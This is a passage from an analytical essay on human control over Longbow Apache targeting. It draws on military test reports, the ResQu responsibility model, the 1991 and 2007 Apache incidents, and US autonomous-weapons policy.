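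Checking with the camera usually means coming out of cover. In the 2014 mock battles at Eglin Air Force Base, crews generally tried to stay out of range of shoulder-fired missiles and small arms. Twice, crews strayed within range and the enemy "killed" an Apache, according to DOT&E. Crews fired half their shots at anti-aircraft vehicles from more than five kilometres away. At that distance, a tank seen from the front looks about as wide as a pencil seen from ten metres. The sight magnifies it, but dust, heat haze and darkness still limit what the gunner can make out.

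Staying hidden has a drawback too. DOT&E reported that in the 2019 test, crews in the older Version 4 Apache stayed below the enemy's line of sight and often failed to find and destroy the enemy's radars.

Workload is harder to measure. After each mission in 2014, the pilots rated theirs on a NASA questionnaire that covers six sources of strain, including time pressure, mental effort and frustration. The two main sources were time pressure and the pilots' critical view of their own performance. When many targets were present, the crew member in the front seat had the extra work of sorting through Link 16 tracks, and would normally check the targets as well.

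However, the pilots rated their overall workload as normal in every mission except the training flights, which suggests that Apache crews are not constantly overloaded. But only 12 pilots took part, and a rating for a whole mission is a poor measure of workload in its busiest 30 seconds. Workload was also lower at night, probably because all the night missions came last, when the pilots had had more practice.

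The 2014 test also recorded what the gunners used to point their cameras. The most common source was a group of preplanned points, which included places marked before take-off and radar tracks from the network. Video from the other Apache in the team accounted for 8 per cent. So even when gunners looked for themselves, they often started from a point that somebody or something else had chosen. Gunners who check a point this way can catch a wrong label, but they won't find a vehicle that nobody has reported.

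### Measuring the person's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to quantify how much a person contributes to such decisions. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they apply their model to a weapon that classifies objects automatically but lets a person decide whether to attack.

Their model measures causal responsibility, which is how much a person's actions affect the outcome. This differs from role responsibility, which is the person's assigned duties. A gunner may have a duty to approve every attack and still have almost no effect on which attacks happen.

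The calculation for the weapon needs four inputs:

- the proportion of objects that are targets
- how well the person can tell targets from other objects
- how well the machine can do so
- the relative costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions.

In the model, sensitivity measures how well targets can be distinguished from non-targets. Suppose a sensor gives each object a score, and targets score higher on average. The sensitivity is the difference between the average scores of targets and non-targets, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within each group. A sensitivity of zero means the sensor can't distinguish the two groups, and at three their scores barely overlap.

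The person in the model has their own reading of each object and also sees the machine's label. A rational person combines the two, so they need less evidence of their own to attack an object the machine labels as a target and more to attack one it labels as harmless.

The person's share of responsibility is then

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z*/*Y*) / H(*Z*)

where *Z* is the outcome (attack or no attack), *Y* is the machine's label, and the slash inside the brackets means "given". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome. If an attack is as likely as not, the entropy is one bit, and if the outcome is certain, it is zero.

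The bottom of the fraction is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before seeing the machine's label, and the top is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's share is zero if the observer can predict the outcome with certainty from the label, and 100 per cent if the label doesn't help the observer predict it at all.

### A weak classifier and a strong one

Suppose 400 of 1,000 objects are targets, and the person has a sensitivity of 1. A weak classifier also has a sensitivity of 1 and labels 69 per cent of objects correctly, while a strong one has a sensitivity of 2.3 and labels 87 per cent correctly. Douer and Meyer (2019) used these values in an experiment on sorting factory items, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The counts below are calculated from their equations, with targets replacing defective items.

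| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Objects labelled as targets | 462 | 425 |
| Of these, the person spares | 97 | 8 |
| Objects labelled as harmless | 538 | 575 |
| Of these, the person attacks | 86 | 8 |
| Uncertainty before seeing the label | 0.99 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Uncertainty after seeing the label | 0.68 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Person's share of responsibility | 69% | 12% |

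The person overrules the weak classifier on 183 of the 1,000 objects and the strong one on only 16, although their authority and eyesight are the same in both cases.

The strong classifier leads to fewer attacks on harmless objects, even though it reduces the crew's share of the decision from 69 to 12 per cent. Alone, the weak classifier would attack 185 harmless objects, and the person's help reduces this to 155. The strong classifier alone would attack 75, and the person reduces this to 73. The person prevents far fewer mistakes in the second case because there are fewer left that they can catch. An army could therefore keep the crew's share high by buying a worse classifier, but more harmless objects would be attacked.

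In the 2018 weapon example, the person's share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

They also find that a human in the loop can have the same share as a human on the loop. This is because the model ignores time. The difference would be large for a crew with two seconds per target, because if the person runs out of time, the attack is stopped when they are in the loop but goes ahead when they are on the loop.

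The penalties for errors in these examples are also questionable for a weapon. In the factory experiment, the penalty for missing a defective item is twice that for rejecting a good one. The weapon example uses the same overall ratio, so identifying a target correctly matters more than identifying a non-target correctly. That may suit a tank battle, but it would be terrible for a road with buses on it. Douer and Meyer report that other values don't change the general pattern, provided the person and the machine's designers agree on them.

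When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, the person's share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent if their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. A crew that cared much more about sparing civilians than the software's designers did should therefore rely less on the labels, even if the software is better at recognising vehicles. To do that sensibly, the crew would have to know what trade-off the designers had made.

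### What the number leaves out

A high share is not necessarily good. A gunner who ignored the machine and decided at random about every target would have a share of 100 per cent, because knowing the machine's label would not help anyone predict the outcome. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming that the person is rational, but somebody measuring a real crew could not make that assumption.

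The opposite problem, a low score for a careful crew, is more serious. Suppose a machine labels 500 of 1,000 objects as targets, and the crew checks every one and overrules the machine once. The formula puts the crew's share of the decision at about 1 per cent. But the object they spared may have been a bus full of people, which a crew that never looked would have destroyed. The formula measures how much the crew changes the pattern of decisions, and gives no extra weight to the rare decision that matters most.

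The model also leaves out much of what a Longbow crew deals with. It assumes that the machine detects every object, which the South Korean radar clearly did not. It has no ranked list of targets, so it can't show how their order affects which ones the crew attack before running out of missiles or time. It also assumes that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's. That is roughly true when a gunner checks a radar label through the camera sight, but not when the gunner watches the same video that the recognition software used.

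The share is an average over many decisions, so an investigator can't use it to determine how responsible a crew was for one strike. Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* and propose two other measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the person's action was.

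In the worked example, one object in five is a signal, which could stand for a target. The machine labels an object as a signal. The chance that it is one would be 72 per cent based on the machine's label alone, and 1 per cent based on the person's own reading alone. Combining the two gives 8 per cent, so the person rejects the object. By the first measure, the person supplied 79 per cent of the information. The object turns out to be a signal, but the rejection still gets the top score for reasonableness because it was the better choice given what the person knew.

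This is a sensible way to judge someone, since it doesn't blame them for bad luck. The exact scores are less convincing, because the reasonableness formula raises the number *e* to the power of each option's expected value, which makes the score depend on the units. In the example, accepting the object scores almost zero, but it would have scored about 20 per cent if the researchers had divided all the gains and losses by ten, which changes nobody's preferences.

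*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead measures how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative action, taking into account what each party knew. For a crew that fired at the wrong vehicle, this seems closer to what an investigator would want to know. Someone would still have to decide which alternative, such as climbing for a better view, was realistic and what the crew should have known.

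The ResQu share is most useful for comparing designs, where it can show that a person assigned to supervise a machine hardly affects what it does. None of these numbers determines moral or legal blame, so a gunner's 12 per cent share of the causal responsibility should not be read as a degree of guilt.

### When people trust a good machine too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice better than their own judgement, as happened when Douer and Meyer tested their model.

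The researchers recruited 60 students, who looked at rectangles on a screen and decided whether each came from a group of mostly longer or mostly shorter ones. A red or green square showed a classifier's output. For half the students, the two groups of rectangles overlapped a lot, which made the task hard. The task was easier for the other half. Every student worked with both a weak and a strong classifier, for 100 rectangles each, and the researchers analysed the second 50 of each set, when the students had already learned the task.

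| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted three of the four results fairly well. The exception was the students with the hard task and the strong classifier, who kept nearly four times the predicted share. As a result, they achieved a sensitivity of only 2.0 with the classifier, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the coloured square every time. A second experiment with 30 other students produced almost the same share, 43 per cent.

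Douer and Meyer's experiment does not show that Apache crews are safe from automation bias. The students could look at each rectangle for up to 30 seconds, as long as a crew might have for a whole list. They saw after every answer whether they had been right, while a crew that fires from behind a ridge may not find out for hours, if at all. The students also had no other tasks and were not under fire. None of the participants were soldiers or pilots, and rectangles of different lengths are a poor substitute for vehicles.

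DOT&E's public reports on the 2014 and 2019 Apache tests don't include counts of how often crews accepted a wrong label or rejected a right one, so the size of any automation bias among these crews is unknown. The student results show that automation bias is not inevitable, and that a person who overrules a machine may be making things worse.

The students also rated their own responsibility. Those with the hard task gave themselves 4.3 out of 7 with the weak classifier and 2.5 with the strong one. The ratings depended more on how good the students thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed. If crews respond the same way, telling them their radar is excellent could make them feel less responsible for what they hit, even if the claim is false.

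### When false alarms hide a real one

People may distrust a machine that gives many false alarms, even when it is right. The second student experiment compared two classifiers with the same sensitivity of 2.3. One was set to avoid missing defective items, so it showed red about 80 per cent of the time. Only 51 per cent of its red signals were right, compared with 99 per cent of its green signals.

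The students gave the red signals about the right weight but trusted the green ones far too little. Their average threshold implies that they rejected roughly one in seven of the good items the classifier had correctly cleared, when they should have rejected almost none. They also rated this classifier's ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the other, although the two classifiers differed only in the threshold their designers had set.

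Apache pilots reacted similarly in a 2014 test, when repeated false alarms made them complacent even about accurate warnings. The AH-64E's threat-warning systems include one that detects missile launches, two that detect radar signals and one that detects lasers. Enemy troops with simulated shoulder-fired missiles took part in 18 of the test's 22 missions, and real enemy radars were used in five.

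DOT&E described the false alarms from the radar and laser warning systems as "frequent and obvious". The pilots had no selective control over the systems, whose displays were cluttered and contradicted each other. DOT&E concluded that the systems reduced the pilots' situational awareness, and recommended upgrading and better integrating them.

This is strong evidence that experienced crews can stop responding to automated warnings that might save their lives. The pilots averaged 675 hours of combat flying, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. But the public report doesn't give the false alarm rate or the number of accurate warnings the pilots ignored.

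The warnings concerned threats to the helicopter, so the finding may not fully apply to target lists. But a crew would have good reason to stop trusting a radar that reported as many false targets as South Korea's did. This distrust could protect civilians if the crew checked each target or held fire, but it could endanger friendly troops if the crew dismissed a correct report of a tank about to attack those troops.

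Crews that distrust the radar's labels don't necessarily check them more carefully. They may ignore the labels on a quiet day but accept them under fire, when they have no time to do anything else.

### The Cognitive Decision Aiding System

The Version 6 AH-64E includes software called the Cognitive Decision Aiding System. In 2019, DOT&E gave its purpose only as improving "pilot situational awareness" and didn't describe its inputs, its outputs or how it works. DOT&E didn't say that the software helps the crew choose targets, though its name suggests this.

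That description could fit software that warns the crew about a ridge ahead, which wouldn't affect decisions about targets, or software that recommends which vehicle to attack, which would influence them a great deal. DOT&E doesn't say that the system recommends or selects targets, so there is no good reason to assume that it does.

DOT&E lists it next to a separate Data Correlation Engine, which merges icons on the display. If two sensors report the same tank, the crew should see one symbol instead of two. This is a sensible way to reduce the clutter that crews complained about in 2014. However, the software has to determine whether two reports concern the same object. If it merged a tank and a nearby lorry by mistake, the crew would see one symbol for two vehicles and might not know to look for the second.

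Pilots said Version 6 was easier to use than Version 4 and reduced their workload. Version 6 included many changes, and DOT&E doesn't credit the improvement to the Cognitive Decision Aiding System or any other single change, so the result doesn't show how well the decision aid works.

### Does automation free the crew to identify targets?

Defenders of automation can reply that the radar spares the crew the tedious work of searching a valley with a camera that has a narrow field of view, leaving them more time and attention to identify what is there.

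Some evidence supports this. In 2019, the Version 6 crews had a lower workload and higher mission success scores than the Version 4 crews. The Version 6 crews' new receiver located enemy radars automatically, so they knew where some of the danger was, while the Version 4 crews had to be more cautious. A crew that knows where the air defences are can choose a safer place to look from. In 2014, Link 16 tracks also helped crews follow vehicles that were driving off in different directions, which gave them more time to work out who was inside.

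But crews can use the time and safety they gain for other things. The Version 6 crews attacked from further away, and the 1995 crews overrode the firing mode to stay behind cover. Both are reasonable ways to try to survive. DOT&E doesn't report whether either group looked at its targets for longer before firing or misidentified fewer of them.

Some automation also fails to reduce the crew's workload. The nose sight's tracking software was meant to do so, but it performed poorly in 2014, and crews tried it only because the test officers urged them to.

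The results of that test suggest that crews most need help in missions where the enemy hides among civilians. Crews succeeded completely in all five land attacks, against a large formation of tanks, rocket launchers and air-defence vehicles. They averaged 3.7 out of 5 in six other missions, where they had to protect a convoy and find a small group of fighters hiding among people playing civilians.

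The comparison is imperfect because the fighters were also fewer and more scattered, and crews without Link 16 had trouble finding them at all. Better detection would therefore have helped, but it would not have enabled crews to tell which trucks carried fighters.

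## What control does the ground commander keep?

A helicopter crew that can't tell which trucks carry fighters may be able to ask the ground commander, who knows where the friendly troops are and often knows where the enemy has been firing from. The commander can also tell the crew to stop. What the commander knows can inform the orders before a mission, what is said over the radio during it and the review afterwards.

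| | Near friendly troops | Deep behind the enemy's front |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Rules of engagement, positions of friendly troops | Rules of engagement, an area, a type of target, conditions for turning back |
| During | Talk with the crew about each target | Reports from the air mission commander, and a call to stop if the radio works |
| Afterwards | Video, and soldiers who can walk to the site | Video and sensor records |

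### Limits set before take-off

The most general limits are the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and against whom soldiers may use force. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), an investigation of a friendly-fire attack, quotes a rule from the manual the Army used to train Apache crews in 1990. If a crew could not tell by looking that a target was hostile, they had to hold fire until at least one report from US or allied forces confirmed that it was, based on its position and orientation. The rule makes sense because a tank far beyond the front line is unlikely to be friendly, but it depends on somebody getting the tank's position right.

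Commanders also draw limits on the map. Any unit may fire into a free-fire area without asking the headquarters that set it up. Firing into a no-fire area requires approval from the headquarters that set it up, except in emergencies such as self-defence. The Longbow Apache has similar zones in the cockpit. Priority fire zones mark where the crew should look for targets first, and no-fire zones mark where they should not shoot. Stockhausen wrote in 1994 that a crew can override a no-fire zone by hand.

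No-fire zones protect places better than they protect people. A commander can draw one around a hospital, but an ambulance loses that protection when it leaves the zone.

Zones also divide targets between helicopters. If three Apaches scan the same valley, their radars may produce nearly the same target list, and three crews with eight missiles each could fire all 24 at the same eight vehicles. To prevent this, the team's leader can draw a priority fire zone for each helicopter and send the zones to the other crews by data link. The crews can also send each other records of what they have already shot at.

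The boundaries affect which vehicles the crews attack. Suppose the valley contains 40 radar returns, and the leader draws zones that hold 22, 14 and four of them. The first two crews each attack the top eight vehicles on their lists, leaving 20 between them. The third crew has eight missiles and only four candidates, so it can attack all four, including one that would have come last on a shared list. The leader may have drawn the boundaries only to keep the helicopters apart, but they also put that vehicle on the third crew's list.

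### When a hill blocks the data link

An Apache with radar can pass targets to an Apache without it only if the two have a working radio link. In September 1998, GAO published a review of whether Longbow Apaches would meet the Army's requirement to transfer target data to one another. The early aircraft reportedly lacked a radio that could send this data without a line of sight, so a hill between two helicopters could block it. Longbow crews hide behind hills for protection from the enemy, and doing so could prevent them from sharing targets.

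GAO recommended that the Defense Department reassess whether the helicopter could carry out its most important missions. The department declined, replying that past analyses had shown the helicopter could, "given that it meets its performance requirements--which it does". This was a weak answer, because the auditors had set out to examine whether the helicopter would meet those requirements.

A blocked radio signal also weakens the commander's control. A commander cannot call off an attack if the order doesn't reach the crew. If one helicopter passes a target to another and the commander doesn't hear about it, the commander cannot correct it. Later Apaches have Link 16, a network that can relay data around obstacles if another participant is in the right place.

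### Approving a target or approving an area

The U.S. Army's 2020 aviation manual separates attacks "in close friendly contact" from attacks "out of friendly contact". In one example of an attack in close friendly contact, a team of Apaches reacts when the enemy engages friendly soldiers. In an example of an attack out of friendly contact, a whole battalion attacks deep in enemy territory to disrupt a mechanised regiment.

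When a helicopter attacks near friendly troops, the ground commander or an observer usually starts with a five-line radio message. It identifies the sender, gives the positions of the friendly troops and the target, describes the target and adds any remarks. The message normally counts as permission to fire, unless the target is dangerously close to friendly troops or the sender tells the crew to wait for a command. The sender and the crew then compare what they see, which helps them confirm that they mean the same object. If the gunner describes a lorry beside a white wall and the observer is looking at one beside a petrol station, they know before firing that they mean different lorries.

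In a deep attack, no friendly soldier is near enough to have that conversation. The ground commander approves an area, a type of target and conditions for turning back, such as losing too many aircraft. The crews then work through their lists inside that area, under the air mission commander.

The manual lists three ways for a battalion to attack. In a continuous attack, one company fights while the others travel or rearm. In a phased attack, a second company joins soon after the first begins. In a maximum destruction attack, all the companies fight at once, which gives the commander the most reports to follow in the least time.

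The radar's speed is another reason to approve targets in bulk. If each target needed a 20-second radio exchange (an assumed figure), approving a full list of 16 would take more than five minutes, and the helicopter would lose most of the speed the Army bought the radar for. The commander can still order the crews to stop, but the order has no effect on a Longbow Hellfire already in flight.

### Showing the target to someone on the ground

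An Apache can transmit the picture from its nose sight to a terminal on the ground. The viewer can check that the crew have found the right object, look for friendly soldiers beside it and see what the people around it are doing. The viewer can then give permission to fire based on both the picture and the crew's report. In the 2014 test at Eglin Air Force Base, an operations centre used this method to clear an Apache crew to fire at the man who had set up a mortar.

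Video may not help the person who knows the area best. A platoon leader under fire has little time to watch a screen, so the viewer may be an officer in an operations centre several kilometres away. That officer can study the picture calmly but may not know that a building in it is a school.

When a crew fires from behind a ridge at a radar symbol, it has no picture to send, so the ground station can only check the symbol's position against the map.

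In both attacks described below, someone outside the helicopter gave permission by radio based on a description that was wrong or incomplete. The US military recorded and investigated both. Neither attack involved automatic ranking, so they are evidence only about whether permission from a distance corrects a crew's mistake.

### Two American vehicles in the desert

Shortly before the ground offensive against Iraq in February 1991, US troops moved about six kilometres into the country and formed an east-west line of armoured vehicles facing north. They reported enemy vehicles further north, and after midnight on 17 February three Apaches went to look for them. The Apache battalion's commander led the flight and acted as a gunner. According to GAO, he had objected to the mission because of the high wind, the lack of moonlight and the nearby friendly troops.

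He found two armoured vehicles, measured their position with his laser and stored it in the helicopter's computer. The screen listed it with other positions, and he read out the wrong one, a search position that the ground unit had radioed to him earlier and that he had typed in himself. The screen did not distinguish typed positions from measured ones. The two positions were about five and a half kilometres apart.

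The ground task force commander answered that this was "exactly where we shot the last vehicle" and told him to attack. The commander believed he was checking the gunner's information, but the coordinates matched the earlier enemy sighting because they came from his own side's report of it.

The vehicles also seemed to fit the description. Soldiers thought they had hit one of two enemy vehicles earlier that night, and the gunner saw two vehicles close together, as if one were picking up the other's crew. They were actually an American Bradley fighting vehicle and an M113 personnel carrier at the north-eastern corner of the US line. The M113's radio had failed, so a sergeant had driven the Bradley over to tell the M113's crew that the Apaches were coming.

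Several clues pointed to the mistake:

- One wingman measured the position and got a different answer, which was close to the truth, but he blamed his navigation system.
- The other wingman's reading supported the first one's. The leader later said that he had not heard it.
- The leader told the ground commander that the targets were to the right of a Bradley that faced north. The coordinates he gave in the same message put them about three kilometres to its left.

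His heading was also inconsistent with the coordinates he had read out. He was flying at 70 degrees, slightly north of east, and the targets were about 3.5 kilometres ahead. They were therefore 3.5 × cos 70°, or about 1.2 kilometres, further north than the helicopter, but the coordinates were for a point 3.7 kilometres further north than the helicopter. Anyone with a map could have worked this out in a minute, but the people on the radio were trying to stop what they thought was an enemy patrol.

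The ground commander repeatedly told the leader to "take them out", and a battalion commander under him agreed. As the leader fired the first missile, he said he hoped the vehicles were not friendly. His two missiles killed two American soldiers and wounded six. He then told his wingmen to fire their guns at the survivors, but almost at once the ground unit reported that friendly vehicles might have been hit, and a ceasefire followed.

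GAO blamed human error, and the Army removed the leader from command of his battalion. An Army investigator found that the ground commander had been right to order the attack, given the coordinates he kept hearing. The leader accepted that the person who fires is always responsible, but said he had fired at "the urging and pestering" of a more senior officer. The leader and the ground commander each seem to have taken the other's confidence as evidence that the target was correct.

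The same kind of check had worked on 1 February. Crews from the same battalion, under the same leader, spotted three vehicles after a warning receiver indicated an enemy radar. They radioed the correct coordinates, and the ground commander told them that the vehicles were about 300 metres from a friendly outpost and did not let them fire. A flight test the next day showed that the receiver mistook an American ground radar for an enemy one. The ground commander had real control in this case because the crews gave him the correct position and he knew something they did not.

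A no-fire zone in the computer would probably have exposed the error of 17 February, since the computer already had the right position. Video is less certain to expose such errors. Two days earlier, another gunner from the battalion had looked at a Bradley in clear daylight, mistaken it for an enemy vehicle and fired a missile at it. The missile missed only because he had selected the wrong sight to guide it.

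### A street in New Baghdad

On 12 July 2007, two Apaches were supporting US soldiers who had come under sporadic fire in the New Baghdad district of Baghdad. The helicopters' attacks killed about a dozen people, including the Reuters journalists Namir Noor-Eldeen and Saeed Chmagh, and wounded two children.

The attack began when the crews saw a group of men about a city block from the American soldiers. One crew reported five or six men with AK-47 rifles and asked for permission to fire. A soldier on the ground, apparently the unit's commander, replied that "we have no personnel east of our position" and that the crew were free to engage, according to Democracy Now!'s *Collateral Murder in Iraq*. He could confirm that the helicopters would not hit American troops, but he had only the crew's description of who the men were.

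After he had given permission, the lead helicopter's gunner saw Noor-Eldeen at the corner of a building, pointing a camera with a long lens at an American vehicle, and reported a rocket-propelled grenade launcher, or RPG. The Army's investigator wrote that the pilot looked at the gunner's picture, glanced outside and agreed that the man was about to fire an RPG. The Washington Examiner's *Military Investigation Matches What Is Seen On Baghdad Strike Tape*, a commentary that defends the crews, quotes this passage. The pilot's mistake shows a risk of relying on shared video, because a second person who has just heard what the picture is supposed to show may well see the same thing.

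The crew's report had some basis. The U.S. Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) contains gun-camera stills that mark a rifle and an RPG among the men, and soldiers photographed both kinds of weapon at the scene. The same stills also mark two cameramen, whom the crews did not recognise. The investigator recommended that US forces be told when journalists are working in their area, which suggests that the ground unit did not know about the cameramen either.

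About five minutes later, a van stopped beside Chmagh, who was badly wounded. The crew radioed that people were "possibly picking up bodies and weapons" and asked permission to fire. In the Democracy Now! transcript, one voice then asks "Picking up the wounded?" and another answers yes. The voices are numbered but not identified, so it is unclear whether the person who gave permission heard this exchange. The U.S. Army's caption for this moment describes two men trying to load a wounded man into the van and does not mention weapons.

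The person on the ground had to decide whether the people were collecting weapons, perhaps to fight again, or rescuing a wounded man. That person had to rely on a few words chosen by a crew who wanted to fire. The crew got permission and destroyed the van. Neither the crew nor the ground unit knew that the driver's two children were inside.

Later the crews saw armed men go into a building and asked to attack it with missiles. This time the ground controller said they could fire only if they had positively identified people with weapons inside, which left the judgement with the crew. Unarmed people were near the building when the first missile hit. The building's owner later told an investigator who worked with WikiLeaks that three families had lived there and that seven residents had died.

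| Attack | What the person giving permission went by | What they did not know | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, two vehicles | Coordinates and a description from the lead gunner | The vehicles were five and a half kilometres away from those coordinates | An automatic check against the map |
| 2007, men in the street | A report of rifles, and the positions of US troops | Two of the men were journalists | Notice that journalists were there |
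| 2007, van | A report of people collecting bodies and perhaps weapons | Children were inside | Video might have shown the rescue, but probably not the children |
| 2007, building | The crew's judgement that armed men were inside | Who else was inside | Someone who knew the building |

### What a review can still put right

The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Army's internal investigation found the 2007 crews had followed the laws of war and their rules of engagement. The investigator credited them with "sound judgment and discrimination". He recommended that journalists wear identifying vests or body armour, that US forces be told where journalists are working, and that the wounded children's families receive condolence payments. None of these three recommendations concerned how crews describe people over the radio, or what a ground commander should ask before giving permission.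 Even if the crews broke no rule, the investigator missed an obvious opportunity to improve the procedure.

The Army's 1991 investigation was also narrow. The investigator reported one day after his appointment and did not consider fatigue, although the leader had slept less than three hours. Lessons from an earlier mistake had not reached the crews. After a gunner fired at a Bradley on 15 February, the brigade commander and the leader discussed having a second helicopter check a gunner's target. They also discussed approaching targets from the south, so that crews could see where the friendly line ended. The brigade commander thought they had agreed to do this on every mission, while the leader thought it applied to one planned attack. None of the pilots GAO interviewed had known before 17 February that they were supposed to approach every target from the south.

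Still, investigators could establish most of what happened in both cases, because there was video of the attacks and American soldiers reached the sites. In 1991 soldiers measured the position of the destroyed vehicles, and in 2007 they found the cameras and their memory cards. After a deep attack, it may be days before friendly soldiers reach the wrecks, if they ever do. If the crew fired at radar symbols, there may be no video either. An investigator could then determine which symbols the crew had chosen but not who had been there. A short list of known mistakes in deep attacks would therefore be poor evidence that such mistakes are rare.

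Most attacks are never examined this closely. DVIDS's *Apache Crews Protect Ground Soldiers During Iraq Operations* (2007), an official news story, describes an attack in Baghdad about three weeks after the one in New Baghdad. After US troops came under fire, Apache crews saw five armed men moving through alleyways and killed four of them. The attack may have been entirely justified, and the two notorious failures can't show how often permission from the ground works.

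### Is the commander's control kept or lost?

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that commanders keep control by setting limits in advance. A commander who chooses the area, the type of target and the conditions for turning back has made the most important decisions, and does not need to approve every shot. Artillery commanders have long worked in much the same way.

This argument fits a deep attack against a large armoured force in open country. A tank regiment is hard to confuse with anything else, few civilians are likely to be driving among its vehicles, and one wrong label in the list probably won't change what kind of people are hit. The investigator of the 1991 attack similarly recommended using Apaches against massed, clearly identified enemy formations, and called it extremely dangerous to have them search for one or two vehicles near friendly troops.

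The commander's limits, however, are only as reliable as the information they are based on. If refugees start using the road through an area an hour after the commander approves it, the order still permits the attack and the radar may still rank their vehicles as targets. To stop the attack, someone has to notice the refugees and have a working radio to report them. Approval should therefore expire quickly and should not cover wheeled vehicles that nobody has looked at.

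Critics can reply that the commander's control is largely lost because the commander approves what other people report. This objection applies well to the mission close to friendly troops, even though that is the one in which the commander discusses individual targets. In both 1991 and 2007, someone on the ground gave explicit permission for the attack and could have refused it, but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to refuse.

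Ground commanders keep some control because they usually know more than the crew about their own troops. On 1 February 1991 that knowledge was enough to stop an attack. Commanders often know much less about strangers in a street, so their permission protects friendly soldiers better than it protects civilians. A radar list could widen this gap, because the crew would be passing on a machine's label for something neither they nor the commander had seen.

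The simplest improvement is for the commander to ask the crew for something that the ground unit did not supply. A crew asked "Are they at these coordinates?" may just read the same numbers back. If the commander in 1991 had asked "How far are they from the nearest Bradley, and in which direction?", he could have compared the answer with his map.

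## Do law and policy treat these weapons as autonomous?

Under US policy, an Apache with the Longbow radar is almost certainly a semi-autonomous weapon, because a crew member selects its targets. This conclusion rests on the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which does not name the Apache.

The label "autonomous" determines how closely senior officials must examine a weapon before the armed forces get it. Whether a particular attack is lawful depends on the law of war, which applies to every weapon, whatever its label.

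### Is the 2023 directive still in force?

The department issued the first version in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Writing in *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version did not radically change the old one and was an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

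In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update, and therefore whether the 2023 text is still in force in December 2026.

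Any new version may well be more permissive. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a still-unpublished targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). An official told Bloomberg that the department's current AI tools do not select or strike targets on their own. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by December an internal memo had set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

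### What counts as selecting a target?

The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon is still autonomous if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

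The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator (which the directive calls cueing), rank selected targets, time the shot and home in on the target. This covers nearly everything the Longbow radar and its missile do. Only ranking is a doubtful fit, because the directive mentions ranking *selected* targets, while the Longbow ranks objects that nobody has selected yet. But the list is not exhaustive, and a system that may point out potential targets can presumably point them out in order of priority.

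The classification therefore depends almost entirely on the word "selected". The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". Identification here seems to mean picking out an object, not establishing whether it is hostile. The definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or what they must see or know, so accepting a radar symbol after two seconds seems to count as selecting a target.

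American diplomats have acknowledged this problem. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system" would exercise little judgment, if any. The US was explaining why its policy requires human "judgment" instead of "control", a word it considers too restrictive. But the example shows that a crew could operate a semi-autonomous weapon correctly, approve every attack and still fall short of the directive's standard of judgment.

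An operator may also select a group, such as the column of enemy tanks by the river. A type of target does not count as a group, so a commander who approves an attack on any T-72 in the valley has left the selection to somebody or something else.

The top 16 of 40 radar returns don't fit the definition of a group very well, because they may be scattered across the valley and have in common only that a ranking rule put them on the list. The crew would therefore have to select them one by one, although the directive doesn't prevent them from doing this with 16 quick approvals.

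### Missiles that find their target after launch

The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it does not cover the laser-guided Hellfire. It covers fire-and-forget missiles, including those that lock on after launch, and classes them as semi-autonomous if they rely on "TTPs to maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. TTPs are the tactics, techniques and procedures that the armed forces teach crews for using the weapon.

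A missile's classification thus depends on how crews use it as well as how engineers built it. A Longbow Hellfire fired at a lone tank in a desert easily meets the condition. It is much harder to argue that the same missile meets it at a busy crossing, where the seeker could find several vehicles that nobody selected.

The word "maximize" also sets no minimum. Suppose again that other vehicles are scattered at random, ten per square kilometre on average. If the area the seeker might have to search contains an average of *n* other vehicles, the chance that it contains none is e^(−*n*).

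| What the crew know | Time since last fix | Chance that no other vehicle is in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity, to within 2 m/s | 30 seconds | 89% |
| Velocity, to within 2 m/s | 60 seconds | 64% |
| Top speed only | 30 seconds | 6% |

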